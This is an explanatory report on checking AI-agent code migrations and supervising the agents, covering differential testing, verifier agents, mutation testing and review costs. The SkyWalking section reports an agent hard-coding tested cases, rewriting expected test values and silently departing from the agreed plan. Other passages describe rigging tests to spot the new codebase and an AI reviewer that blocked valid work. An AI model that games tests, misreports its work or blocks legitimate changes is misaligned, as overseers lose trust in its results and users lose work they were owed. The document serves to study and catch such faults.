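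A migration makes this sorting much easier, because almost no behaviour is supposed to change. But DiffTestGen can't currently check a whole migration. It handles changes to at most three source files, and its tests call Python functions directly, so they wouldn't run on a port to another language. It also compares only output and errors, so it would probably miss a leftover file like the one in the SQLite migration.

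### Six agents looking for a counterexample

The verifiers in SWE Refactor Bench search whole codebases for differences, regardless of language. They rejected 60 of the 88 migrations that reached them. The median time to find a counterexample was 17 minutes, while agents had hours to do the migration itself.

Verifiers that found nothing stopped after a median of 33 minutes, although they had an hour. Some may have given up too early, as agents often do.

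The verifiers were most useful where the fixed checks were easiest to pass. They rejected most of the build-tool migrations that reached them but fewer than half of the framework migrations. This is probably because tests of a program's code usually still pass when only its build tool has changed.

Hong and colleagues also examined whether all six verifiers were needed. A verifier's model mattered far more than its instructions. The two verifiers that ran on Claude Opus 5 found counterexamples for 55.7% and 53.4% of the migrations, even though one was assigned an area to search and the other could search anywhere. The other four used weaker models and found counterexamples for 21.6% to 26.1%.

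Four migrations failed only because one of the four weaker verifiers found a fault that the other five verifiers missed. With the two Opus verifiers alone, the benchmark would have accepted at least 32 migrations instead of 28. A team that can't afford six verifiers should therefore start with the strongest model available and add different models if it has money left.

The Opus verifiers found counterexamples in 40.8% of their searches of Opus's migrations and 65.0% of their searches of other models' migrations. Opus's migrations probably had fewer faults, since the other four verifiers also found counterexamples less often in them (17.1% against 29.1%). The Opus verifiers' lower rate on Opus's migrations is therefore weak evidence that a verifier might overlook mistakes its own model tends to make.

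This comparison can't find faults that every current model misses, because no verifier would have reported them. Such faults are plausible, since models from several companies lost the same details in Conduit and PyCryptodome. The risk is greater if the agent that wrote the code also writes the tests and the rules for ignoring noise.

### Why a counterexample has to run

A verifier must provide a test that runs to reject a migration, not just describe a problem. The model that Spotify used to review Honk's changes had no such requirement, and it blocked valid work.

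The test must pass on the original code, which rules out broken tests. It must also give the same result three times, which rules out most tests that fail at random. A test that fails one time in five has less than a 1% chance of failing three times in a row.

Repetition also excludes real faults that appear only occasionally, such as one that occurs when two requests arrive at the same instant. DiffTestGen's rule for unstable tests has the same drawback. On a real project, it would make sense to keep the excluded reports for a person to examine.

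A test could be rigged to meet all the mechanical requirements by detecting which codebase it is running on and failing on the new one. Hong and colleagues reject any test they find doing this. For cmark, they also gave the verifiers a list of 15 permitted areas and 11 forbidden ones. The forbidden areas included behaviour that the original also gets wrong and the internal layout of data.

After the review, the agent can still run an executable counterexample to check a repair, and the team can add it to the test suite to catch the fault if it returns.

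### A parity harness for code without tests

Some old systems have no tests to start from. Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* describes how the company moved a 40,000-line reservoir simulator from Fortran 77 to C++ for a European energy operator. The simulator's only documentation was scattered across old PDFs and code comments. This is a vendor's account of its own project, so it's more useful for explaining the method than for judging how well the method works.

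Routines in Fortran 77 often share data through blocks of global memory, which any part of the program can read or change. A routine may therefore have no explicit inputs or outputs to compare. Before migrating anything, Mistral built a parity harness, which is code that saves the old program's state at chosen points and compares the new program's state with it.

In Mistral's example, one routine calculates the density of gas and stores it under the name `RHOG`. Simplified, the harness does this:

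```
! Fortran: save the density
WRITE (20, *) RHOG(1)

// C++: compare the new result with the saved value
expect_equal(gasDensity(gas, pressure), 42.71834);
```

The harness compares the final results and a set of intermediate values that the client's engineers considered critical. The intermediate values let agents test one module before the rest of the program exists. They also narrow down where a fault began, and they can expose two errors that cancel out in the final result.

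The harness saves the density to seven digits, so it can't detect a difference beyond the seventh. The way a harness saves numbers can therefore set a tolerance even if nobody chose one. The harness also checks only the situations that the recorded runs reach. If none of the runs involves very high pressure, the code that handles it goes unchecked.

Matching numbers also don't show whether the new code is well designed or free of needless structure. In Mistral's first attempt, agents worked alone for a week, each translating one Fortran routine. The result worked, but it kept the original's global memory and jumps between lines, and the company decided it was only Fortran in C++ syntax. Mistral got much better code after adding an agent to review code quality.

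Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI*, another vendor's guide, also recommends planning how to compare the old and new programs before changing any code. An AI drafts tests that compare their outputs, and the team decides whether the tests are sufficient and which cases an expert should check by hand.

### Checking that the tests can fail

A test that passes may be too weak to notice a fault. Mutation testing measures this by making copies of a program, each with one small deliberate bug, and running the tests on them. Each copy is called a mutant. For example, suppose the library charges a fine after 14 days:

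```
if days_late > 14:     # original
if days_late >= 14:    # mutant
```

Tests with books that are 3 and 30 days late pass on both versions, so they miss the bug. A test with a book that is exactly 14 days late catches it. The mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail:

$$M = \frac{\text{mutants caught}}{\text{all mutants}}$$

Goel and colleagues used this method in their Microsoft study to check whether the many tests agents write are any good. They injected 1,962 bugs into agents' successful fixes for 271 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

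| Tests | Injected bugs caught |
|---|---|
| Existing tests in the files that the agents edited | 45.6% |
| Tests that the agents added or changed | 68.1% |
| The benchmark's tests for the task | 77.1% |

The agents' tests were useful, though not as good as the benchmark's. They also caught 102 bugs (5.2% of the total) that the benchmark's tests missed. Even together, the two sets missed up to 18% of the bugs.

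The benchmark's tests were worst at detecting changed constants, such as a different number. They caught 66% of those bugs, compared with 88% of the bugs that altered a condition. The forgotten placeholder in Bun was also a wrong constant.

Agents rarely confirm that their tests can fail. Of the records for fixes that included new or changed tests, only 8.7% showed tests failing before the fix and passing afterwards. A migration has no existing bug to make a new test fail, so adding one deliberately is one of the few ways to find out whether the test can fail.

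Mutation testing can only inject bugs into code that exists, so tests of the new system could get a perfect mutation score even if the agent had left out a whole feature. It would be better to inject bugs into the old system as well and check whether the recorded comparisons detect them. If changing some part of the old program never changes a recorded result, an agent could omit that part without failing a check.

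Anthropic's Claude Code plugin for modernising old software uses deliberate defects. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) outlines the plugin's intended workflow but doesn't report a test of it. Turner teaches data science at the University of Virginia and doesn't work for Anthropic, but without a test his description is in effect another vendor account.

The plugin first turns the old program's behaviour into a list of testable rules, each with a reference to the code it came from. The user approves a plan before the agent writes anything. Afterwards, the plugin runs the old and new versions on identical inputs, with declared tolerances for decimal numbers. It then generates more edge cases and inserts defects to check that the tests catch them.

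The result is one of three verdicts. PROVEN is the best, PARTLY PROVEN comes with a list of what is missing, and NOT PROVEN means something differed, a test failed or nothing ran. Returning NOT PROVEN when nothing ran is a sensible safeguard, because agents in XStack often submitted work they had never run to the end.

"Proven" is too strong a word for the best verdict, though. It can only mean that the two versions agreed on every input the plugin tried and that the tests caught the defects the plugin inserted. A team with a PROVEN migration should still check whether those inputs include the unusual ones its own customers send.

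## What human supervision catches and what it costs

A differential test compares only the behaviour that somebody chose to record, and a hack passes if it produces the right output. People still have to spend time deciding what to record and judging the design. One open-source maintainer has described doing this work in a migration, and Microsoft has published figures on hundreds of agent-written changes to a single product.

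### Replacing SkyWalking's scripting engine

Apache SkyWalking is a nine-year-old program that monitors other software. Users define what it measures by writing expressions in small special-purpose languages, and it used to rely on Groovy, a general scripting language, to run those expressions. Apache SkyWalking's *Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project* describes how a maintainer used AI agents to remove Groovy and compile the expressions directly. The agents changed about 77,000 lines in ten large pull requests over about five weeks. The maintainer estimates that the work, which included a new queue system and updated tests, would normally have taken a senior engineer five to eight months.

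Before any agent wrote code, the maintainer decided what could change. The agents could redesign the internal compiler, but expression syntax, setting names, and metric names and labels had to stay byte-for-byte identical because users had built dashboards and alerts on them.

The maintainer then designed a test that ran more than 1,290 expressions through both the old and new engines and required identical results. Every pull request also had to pass tests that started the whole server with real storage. Claude Code wrote most of the code, Gemini reviewed each large change, and Codex handled small, well-defined jobs and reviewed tests.

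Three kinds of fault still appeared. When Claude ran into something that conflicted with the plan, it improvised a workaround instead of stopping to report the conflict, and sometimes broke the intended design without mentioning it. The maintainer learned to watch for this and regularly cancelled the task, corrected the plan and started again.

The other two faults concern tests. Suppose a library charges 10 cents a day for a late book, but an agent's version charges 8. A test that expects 50 cents for five days fails, and the agent can make it pass in two ways without repairing anything:

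```python
# A hack: the code treats the tested case separately.
def fine(days):
    if days == 5:
        return 50
    return days * 8

assert fine(5) == 50

# A wrong expected value: the agent changes the test instead.
def fine(days):
    return days * 8

assert fine(5) == 40
```

Claude did both on SkyWalking. Running the old engine beside the new one makes them easier to catch, because the old engine supplies the expected value and a special case for one expression leaves the others wrong. But a hack that always gives the right answer still passes, even if it ignores the design of the surrounding code and nobody can extend it. The maintainer had to read the code to find those hacks.

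Codex itself caught the wrong expected values, so at least some of this checking doesn't need a person. The maintainer still credits the project's success to close human guidance. That's plausible, but nobody tried the same migration without it, and the account doesn't include the number of interruptions, the hours spent supervising or any regressions after release. The account is good evidence that these faults occur, but weak evidence of how common they are or how much work they cause.

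### 878 pull requests to the .NET runtime

Microsoft's figures cover far more changes, but they come from ordinary development rather than a migration. The dotnet/runtime codebase, about 14 million lines long, contains the core of .NET, Microsoft's platform for building and running programs. Between May 2025 and March 2026, its maintainers asked GitHub's Copilot coding agent for 878 pull requests. Microsoft reports that they merged 535, closed 253 without merging them, and had yet to decide on 90. The merge rate among decided pull requests was 67.9%, compared with 87.1% for Microsoft's own staff and 79.7% for outside contributors.

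Toub, who wrote the report and also directed the Copilot runtime migration, warns that agents and people did different work. People kept the complicated tasks that needed judgement and gave the agent narrower ones, which should have raised its merge rate. But they also used it for experiments they might never have merged. Of the 253 closed pull requests, 112 were abandoned or expired as drafts. Without those, the agent's rate would be 79%, though removing abandoned work would raise the human rates too.

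The kind of task made a large difference:

| Kind of task | Pull requests | Share merged, of those decided |
|---|---|---|
| Removing old code | 77 | 84.7% |
| Tests | 99 | 75.6% |
| Refactoring | 86 | 69.7% |
| Bug fixes | 317 | 69.4% |
| Documentation | 52 | 68.1% |
| Updates and upgrades | 44 | 67.4% |
| New features | 131 | 64.5% |
| Performance | 46 | 54.5% |

The size of a change mattered less. Maintainers merged 80% of changes of up to 10 lines, 64% of those between 101 and 500 lines, and 72% of the 32 longer than 1,000 lines. Toub suggests the longest changes did well because they tended to be mechanical jobs with a clear scope.

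Even removal, the agent's best category, needed supervision. Toub once asked it to delete obsolete version checks throughout the codebase, but it searched only part of the code and left many checks in the tests until he told it to search everywhere. In a migration, the same mistake would leave parts of the old stack in place.

The agent did worse when it had to choose a design. One task was to make an internal hashing function use BCrypt, a cryptography library that comes with Windows. The agent produced a tangle of conditionals, which tell the compiler to include different code on different platforms. Simplified, one might look like this:

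```csharp
#if WINDOWS
    HashWithBCrypt(data, result);
#else
    HashInCSharp(data, result);
#endif
```

Such blocks become hard to follow when a file has many of them. The agent put each platform's code in its own file only after several rounds of feedback. It couldn't test the result because it ran on Linux. The change made some compiled programs larger. The maintainers closed the pull request after more than 20 commits.

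Maintainers later reverted 3 of the 535 merged agent changes (0.6%) and 33 of 4,251 others (0.8%), a difference too small to be meaningful. This is reassuring about the agent and its reviewers together, but not about the agent alone, because people had added their own commits to 52% of the merged agent pull requests, compared with 10% of those that people wrote. A revert count also misses faults that someone fixed in a later change.

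### Before the run: boundaries and preparation

The best way to avoid missing details that no test covers is to decide in advance what must not change. SkyWalking's maintainer knew that other people's dashboards depended on its metric names, but an agent could not have learned this from the code.

Preparation also determines whether an agent can check its own work. When Microsoft first enabled the Copilot agent, the codebase had no instructions for it, and a firewall blocked the packages it needed to build the program, so it submitted code it couldn't compile. After the first fixes to this setup, the share of its pull requests that maintainers merged rose from 38.1% to 69%.

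The figures don't fully support Toub's conclusion that preparation matters more than the model. Only 24 of the pull requests date from the first month, when the fixes began, and the 38.1% merge rate would correspond to 8 merged out of 21. The rate was about 62% from June to October and only settled around 71% in the winter, by which time the models had improved and the maintainers had learned which tasks to assign. The first fixes also combined written instructions with access to the packages. An agent that can build and test its code will do better, so the effect of the instructions alone is unknown.

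Some individual instructions did seem to help. The agent often exposed internal functions so that it could test them, but it did so much less after the maintainers told it not to.

Addy Osmani, an engineer who has also co-written a post for Anthropic's Claude Code team, suggests dividing an old codebase into three zones (*Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, 2026). In green zones, which have good tests and few connections to other code, agents can work freely. In yellow zones, agents first write tests that record what the code does now. In red zones, such as payments and permissions, a person works with the agent at every step. Osmani insists that a person should assign the zones. A yellow zone turns green only when it has those tests and its owner has reviewed the agent's first changes.

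These zones would be a sensible way to order a gradual migration. They help less when a team replaces everything at once, because the agents have to translate the red zones too, but the map could still show where people should focus their review.

Osmani also advises writing down only what an agent can't infer from the code, such as the reason for a strange design. Anthropic warns that instruction files that are too long cause Claude to ignore the rules in them. McMillan's experiment found no such effect in files of 25 to 500 lines, so the stronger reason to keep files short may be that people have to write and maintain them.

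How long this preparation takes depends on how much somebody already knows. Sumner needed about three hours with Claude to settle Bun's main translation rules, but he had created Bun. A team whose original developers have left would first have to find out what users depend on. Anthropic's *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* says that in large organisations, agents can finish the code in months, but change management still determines how long the project takes. It recommends settling the target, the "certificate" and the promotion policy, which presumably means agreeing what evidence will show that the new system is ready and who can put it into service.

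### Approving the plan

Claude Code has a plan mode, in which the agent can read files and propose an approach but can't change anything until the user approves. This is the cheapest moment to prevent overengineering. In the library's move from Flask to Starlette, the plan might include this line:

```
4. Add a ResponseFactory so that we can support other formats later.
```

Deleting the line takes a few seconds, but once the factory exists, somebody has to notice it, work out that nothing needs it, and change all the code that calls it.

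Plan approval is much less useful for catching missed details. If the agent hasn't noticed that Flask sorts the keys in its responses, the plan will omit this behavior, and the person approving it will have to remember it. SkyWalking's maintainer considers plan mode essential for architectural work, but found that while it was good at collecting facts about the code, it could not supply the principles behind the design.

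There is little evidence beyond such accounts. In the .NET data, a model classified only 1.8% of people's comments on merged agent pull requests as questioning the overall approach. It classified 41 of the closed pull requests as having the wrong approach, about 5% of all the pull requests that maintainers decided on. Approving a plan for every task would therefore have prevented few failures, but most of these tasks were small and well defined. Anthropic advises skipping the plan if you could describe the change in one sentence. A migration never meets that test, and a mistaken plan can waste days of work, so spending an hour or two on the plan is easy to justify.

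### Interrupting the agent

A person who can interrupt an agent catches it when it departs from a good plan. Mistral's three attempts at its Fortran migration come closest to comparing runs with and without someone available to step in. The second attempt, which added the reviewing agent, produced much better code than the first, but the agents eventually hit a bug, tried a few fixes and stalled. For the third, Mistral had a person run the agents one module at a time, which maintained the code quality and got the agents past the bugs. The third attempt also benefited from lessons learned in the first two, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the person.

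Supervision requires someone to watch the agent, and people soon stop paying close attention. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it edits a file or runs most commands. Anthropic acknowledges that by the tenth request "you're not really reviewing anymore, you're just clicking through". Reviewers should therefore catch more problems if the agent stops at a few meaningful points, such as the end of each module, than if it asks for hundreds of routine approvals.

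Correcting an agent repeatedly has its own drawback, because every failed attempt stays in the agent's context window. Anthropic recommends starting a new session with better instructions after two failed corrections of the same fault. It also says that making a specification precise is a better use of time than watching the agent carry it out.

Bun's migration had 64 agents running at once, too many for anyone to watch. In Anthropic's guide to large migrations, agents mark anything they can't translate with confidence, so that other agents or people can search for the marks and return to them. This only works if the agent recognises that it is unsure, and Claude's behaviour on SkyWalking suggests that it often improvises instead.

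### Reviewing the result

A reviewer who knows a system can recognise that a change is wrong even when the agent did exactly what it was told. Toub asked the Copilot agent to make .NET reject a form of search pattern that it had always accepted. The agent did this neatly and updated the tests to match, so an automatic check would have shown only that every test passed. When Toub read the changed tests, he realised that the old ones recorded a deliberate decision, and he closed the pull request.

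He also warns that the agent sometimes writes tests that treat an existing bug as correct. Two-thirds of the lines it added were tests, so there was a lot to read. Maintainers in METR's study also found that about half of the AI changes that passed their tests weren't good enough to merge.

This kind of reading is slow. On a flight in January 2026, Toub used his phone to start nine pull requests. He estimates that changes of that complexity need at least 30 to 60 minutes of review each, so in a few hours of spare time he created four and a half to nine hours of work for other people. A week later, three of the nine were still open, even though he had been pressing reviewers to look at them.

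The work also falls on a few people. Toub and one colleague wrote 36% of the human comments on the agent's pull requests. The agent's median merged pull request received 10 comments, compared with 7 for people's own changes. Old code seems to need more discussion than new code, which would add to the review work in migrations. Reviewers left about 3.7 comments per 100 lines on the .NET runtime and 0.4 on a project that Microsoft had started in 2025, though the runtime is also far larger and more complicated.

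### What a person can check in a million lines

The average merged agent pull request to the .NET runtime changed 237 lines. If each takes 30 to 60 minutes to review, one person would need 2,100 to 4,200 hours to review a million lines, or one to two years of full-time work. Finishing in the 11 days that Bun's rewrite took would require 24 to 48 people working eight hours every day. These figures are rough because comparing a line-by-line port with its original is probably quicker than judging new code, but even at five times the speed, the review would take one person months.

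People can read a sample instead. Suppose the agents make the same mistake in 5% of a codebase's 1,448 files, the number in Bun's Zig version. Somebody who reads 60 files at random has a 95% chance of meeting it:

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

If the mistake is in only one file, the chance is 60 in 1,448, or about 4%. At Toub's pace, reading 60 files of Bun's average length would take 45 to 95 hours.

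This arithmetic is the best argument for correcting the process instead of the code. Reviewing a sample is a good way to find recurring mistakes, and changing the rule that caused them also repairs the files that nobody read. In Anthropic's guide, when reviewers keep finding the same mistake, the person in charge adds a sentence to the rules and has the agents regenerate the affected files, so nobody repairs the translated code by hand.

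Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic Labs, ran the entire migration three times when he moved a Python program to 165,000 lines of TypeScript. After each of the first two runs, he revised the rules according to what had gone wrong and threw away the code. Agents then compared every command's output with the original's. Over four nights, they also wrote and ran their own tests of the whole program and found small faults that his seven prepared scenarios had missed.

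Discarding a finished migration and regenerating the code makes sense now that models write it, if the model's time costs little compared with a person's. Anthropic says that writing the rules and trying them on a few files take people the most time, and that later stages need progressively less human judgement. The method depends on a strong check, because without one nobody knows which rule to change. Regenerating a file can also introduce a fault that the previous version didn't have.

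Supervising agents by changing their rules does little about mistakes that happen only once. A wrong number in one file, such as Bun's forgotten placeholder, gives nobody a reason to change a rule. Finding these mistakes takes differential testing, a search for unfinished work or a user complaint.

### Review times and missed defects in 2026

Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams, tracked 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams as they moved from low to high use of AI. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* summarises its data from March 2026. Developers merged considerably more pull requests, but the median review took more than five times as long. Incidents per pull request more than tripled, and the defect rate per developer rose from 9% to 54%.

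Those increases are alarming, but they come from comparing different levels of AI use, not agent-written changes with human-written ones. Teams that adopted AI quickly may have changed in other ways at the same time. The average review time only doubled while the median rose fivefold, which could happen if quick reviews became slow and the slowest ones changed less.

Reviewers may also become less demanding as they see more agent-written changes. *A practical guide to risk-based code review* (Buenahora, 2026) cites an unnamed study in which reviewers who saw more AI-written pull requests raised their approval rate from 30.1% to 36.8%. They also left 22% fewer comments on specific lines, and pull requests waited more than three times as long. Reviewer fatigue would produce this pattern, but so would better code combined with a longer queue.

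Review was also a bottleneck at Anthropic. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that each engineer's code output had grown by 200% in a year and that many pull requests got only a skim. After the company introduced automatic review by a team of agents, the share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. But more comments aren't necessarily better. Anthropic's best-practices guide warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even in sound work, and that an agent that acts on all of them will overengineer by adding extra layers, needless checks and tests for impossible cases. The guide advises telling reviewers to report only gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

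The most encouraging figures come from the Claude Code team. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, reports that the team's merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. The total number of reverts may still have risen, since exactly twice as many pull requests with a 40% lower share reverted would mean 20% more reverts. Still, judged by the share reverted, the team was not trading quality for speed.

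None of these figures shows how many defects reviewers missed, because the data include only defects that someone found. To measure that, researchers would have to plant known faults in agent-written changes and count how many the reviewers catch, as mutation testing does for tests.

### The case for fewer rules and check-ins

Some supervision exists only because earlier models were unreliable. The .NET maintainers at first made the Copilot agent build the whole codebase before every task, because otherwise it would run out of time. By January 2026 the agent no longer had that problem, and the rule only made simple questions take at least half an hour. After the maintainers removed the rule, short exchanges took minutes. Anthropic cut a large part of Claude Code's standing instructions, and Spotify removed its reviewing model, for the same reason.

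Anthropic is also automating some approvals. When it launched its automatic review, it left approval to people. By November, *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) announced that Claude could also approve the pull requests that a team's policy allows. The Claude Code team already uses a classifier to decide whether a change needs approval from two people, one or none, though changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author, as long as reverts and incidents don't increase.

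This is a reasonable way to use scarce attention. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* argues that reading every line by hand can't keep up once agents write most of the code, and the arithmetic above supports this. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* recommends that people judge whether a change does what the plan intended and whether its risk is acceptable. Anthropic profits when customers let Claude do more, but the .NET maintainers ran into the same review bottleneck, and Toub also wants AI to take over the mechanical part of reviewing.

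A lighter review policy won't necessarily relieve the people under the most pressure. Some companies require the owners of each part of the code to approve every change to it. A speaker named Shevchenko told InfoQ (2026) that letting owners rely on AI review for their own changes saves them from waiting. But if a team has only a few owners, they will still spend nearly all their time reviewing everyone else's agent-written changes.

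The Claude Code team's results also depend on conditions a migration may lack. Its staff use most new features before customers do, and it can switch a faulty one off quickly. Osmani argues that an agent's freedom should depend on how much damage a mistake could do and how easily people could notice and undo it, not on how confident the model is. By that standard, even an excellent model needs close supervision when it replaces a whole system in one step, but much less when it replaces one component at a time and the old one is kept ready to restore.

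Better models can make some rules unnecessary, but not all of them. An agent that can work out how to build the program doesn't need a rule telling it how. But it may have no way to discover a promise to users that certain names will never change, so it may still need a rule that records that promise.
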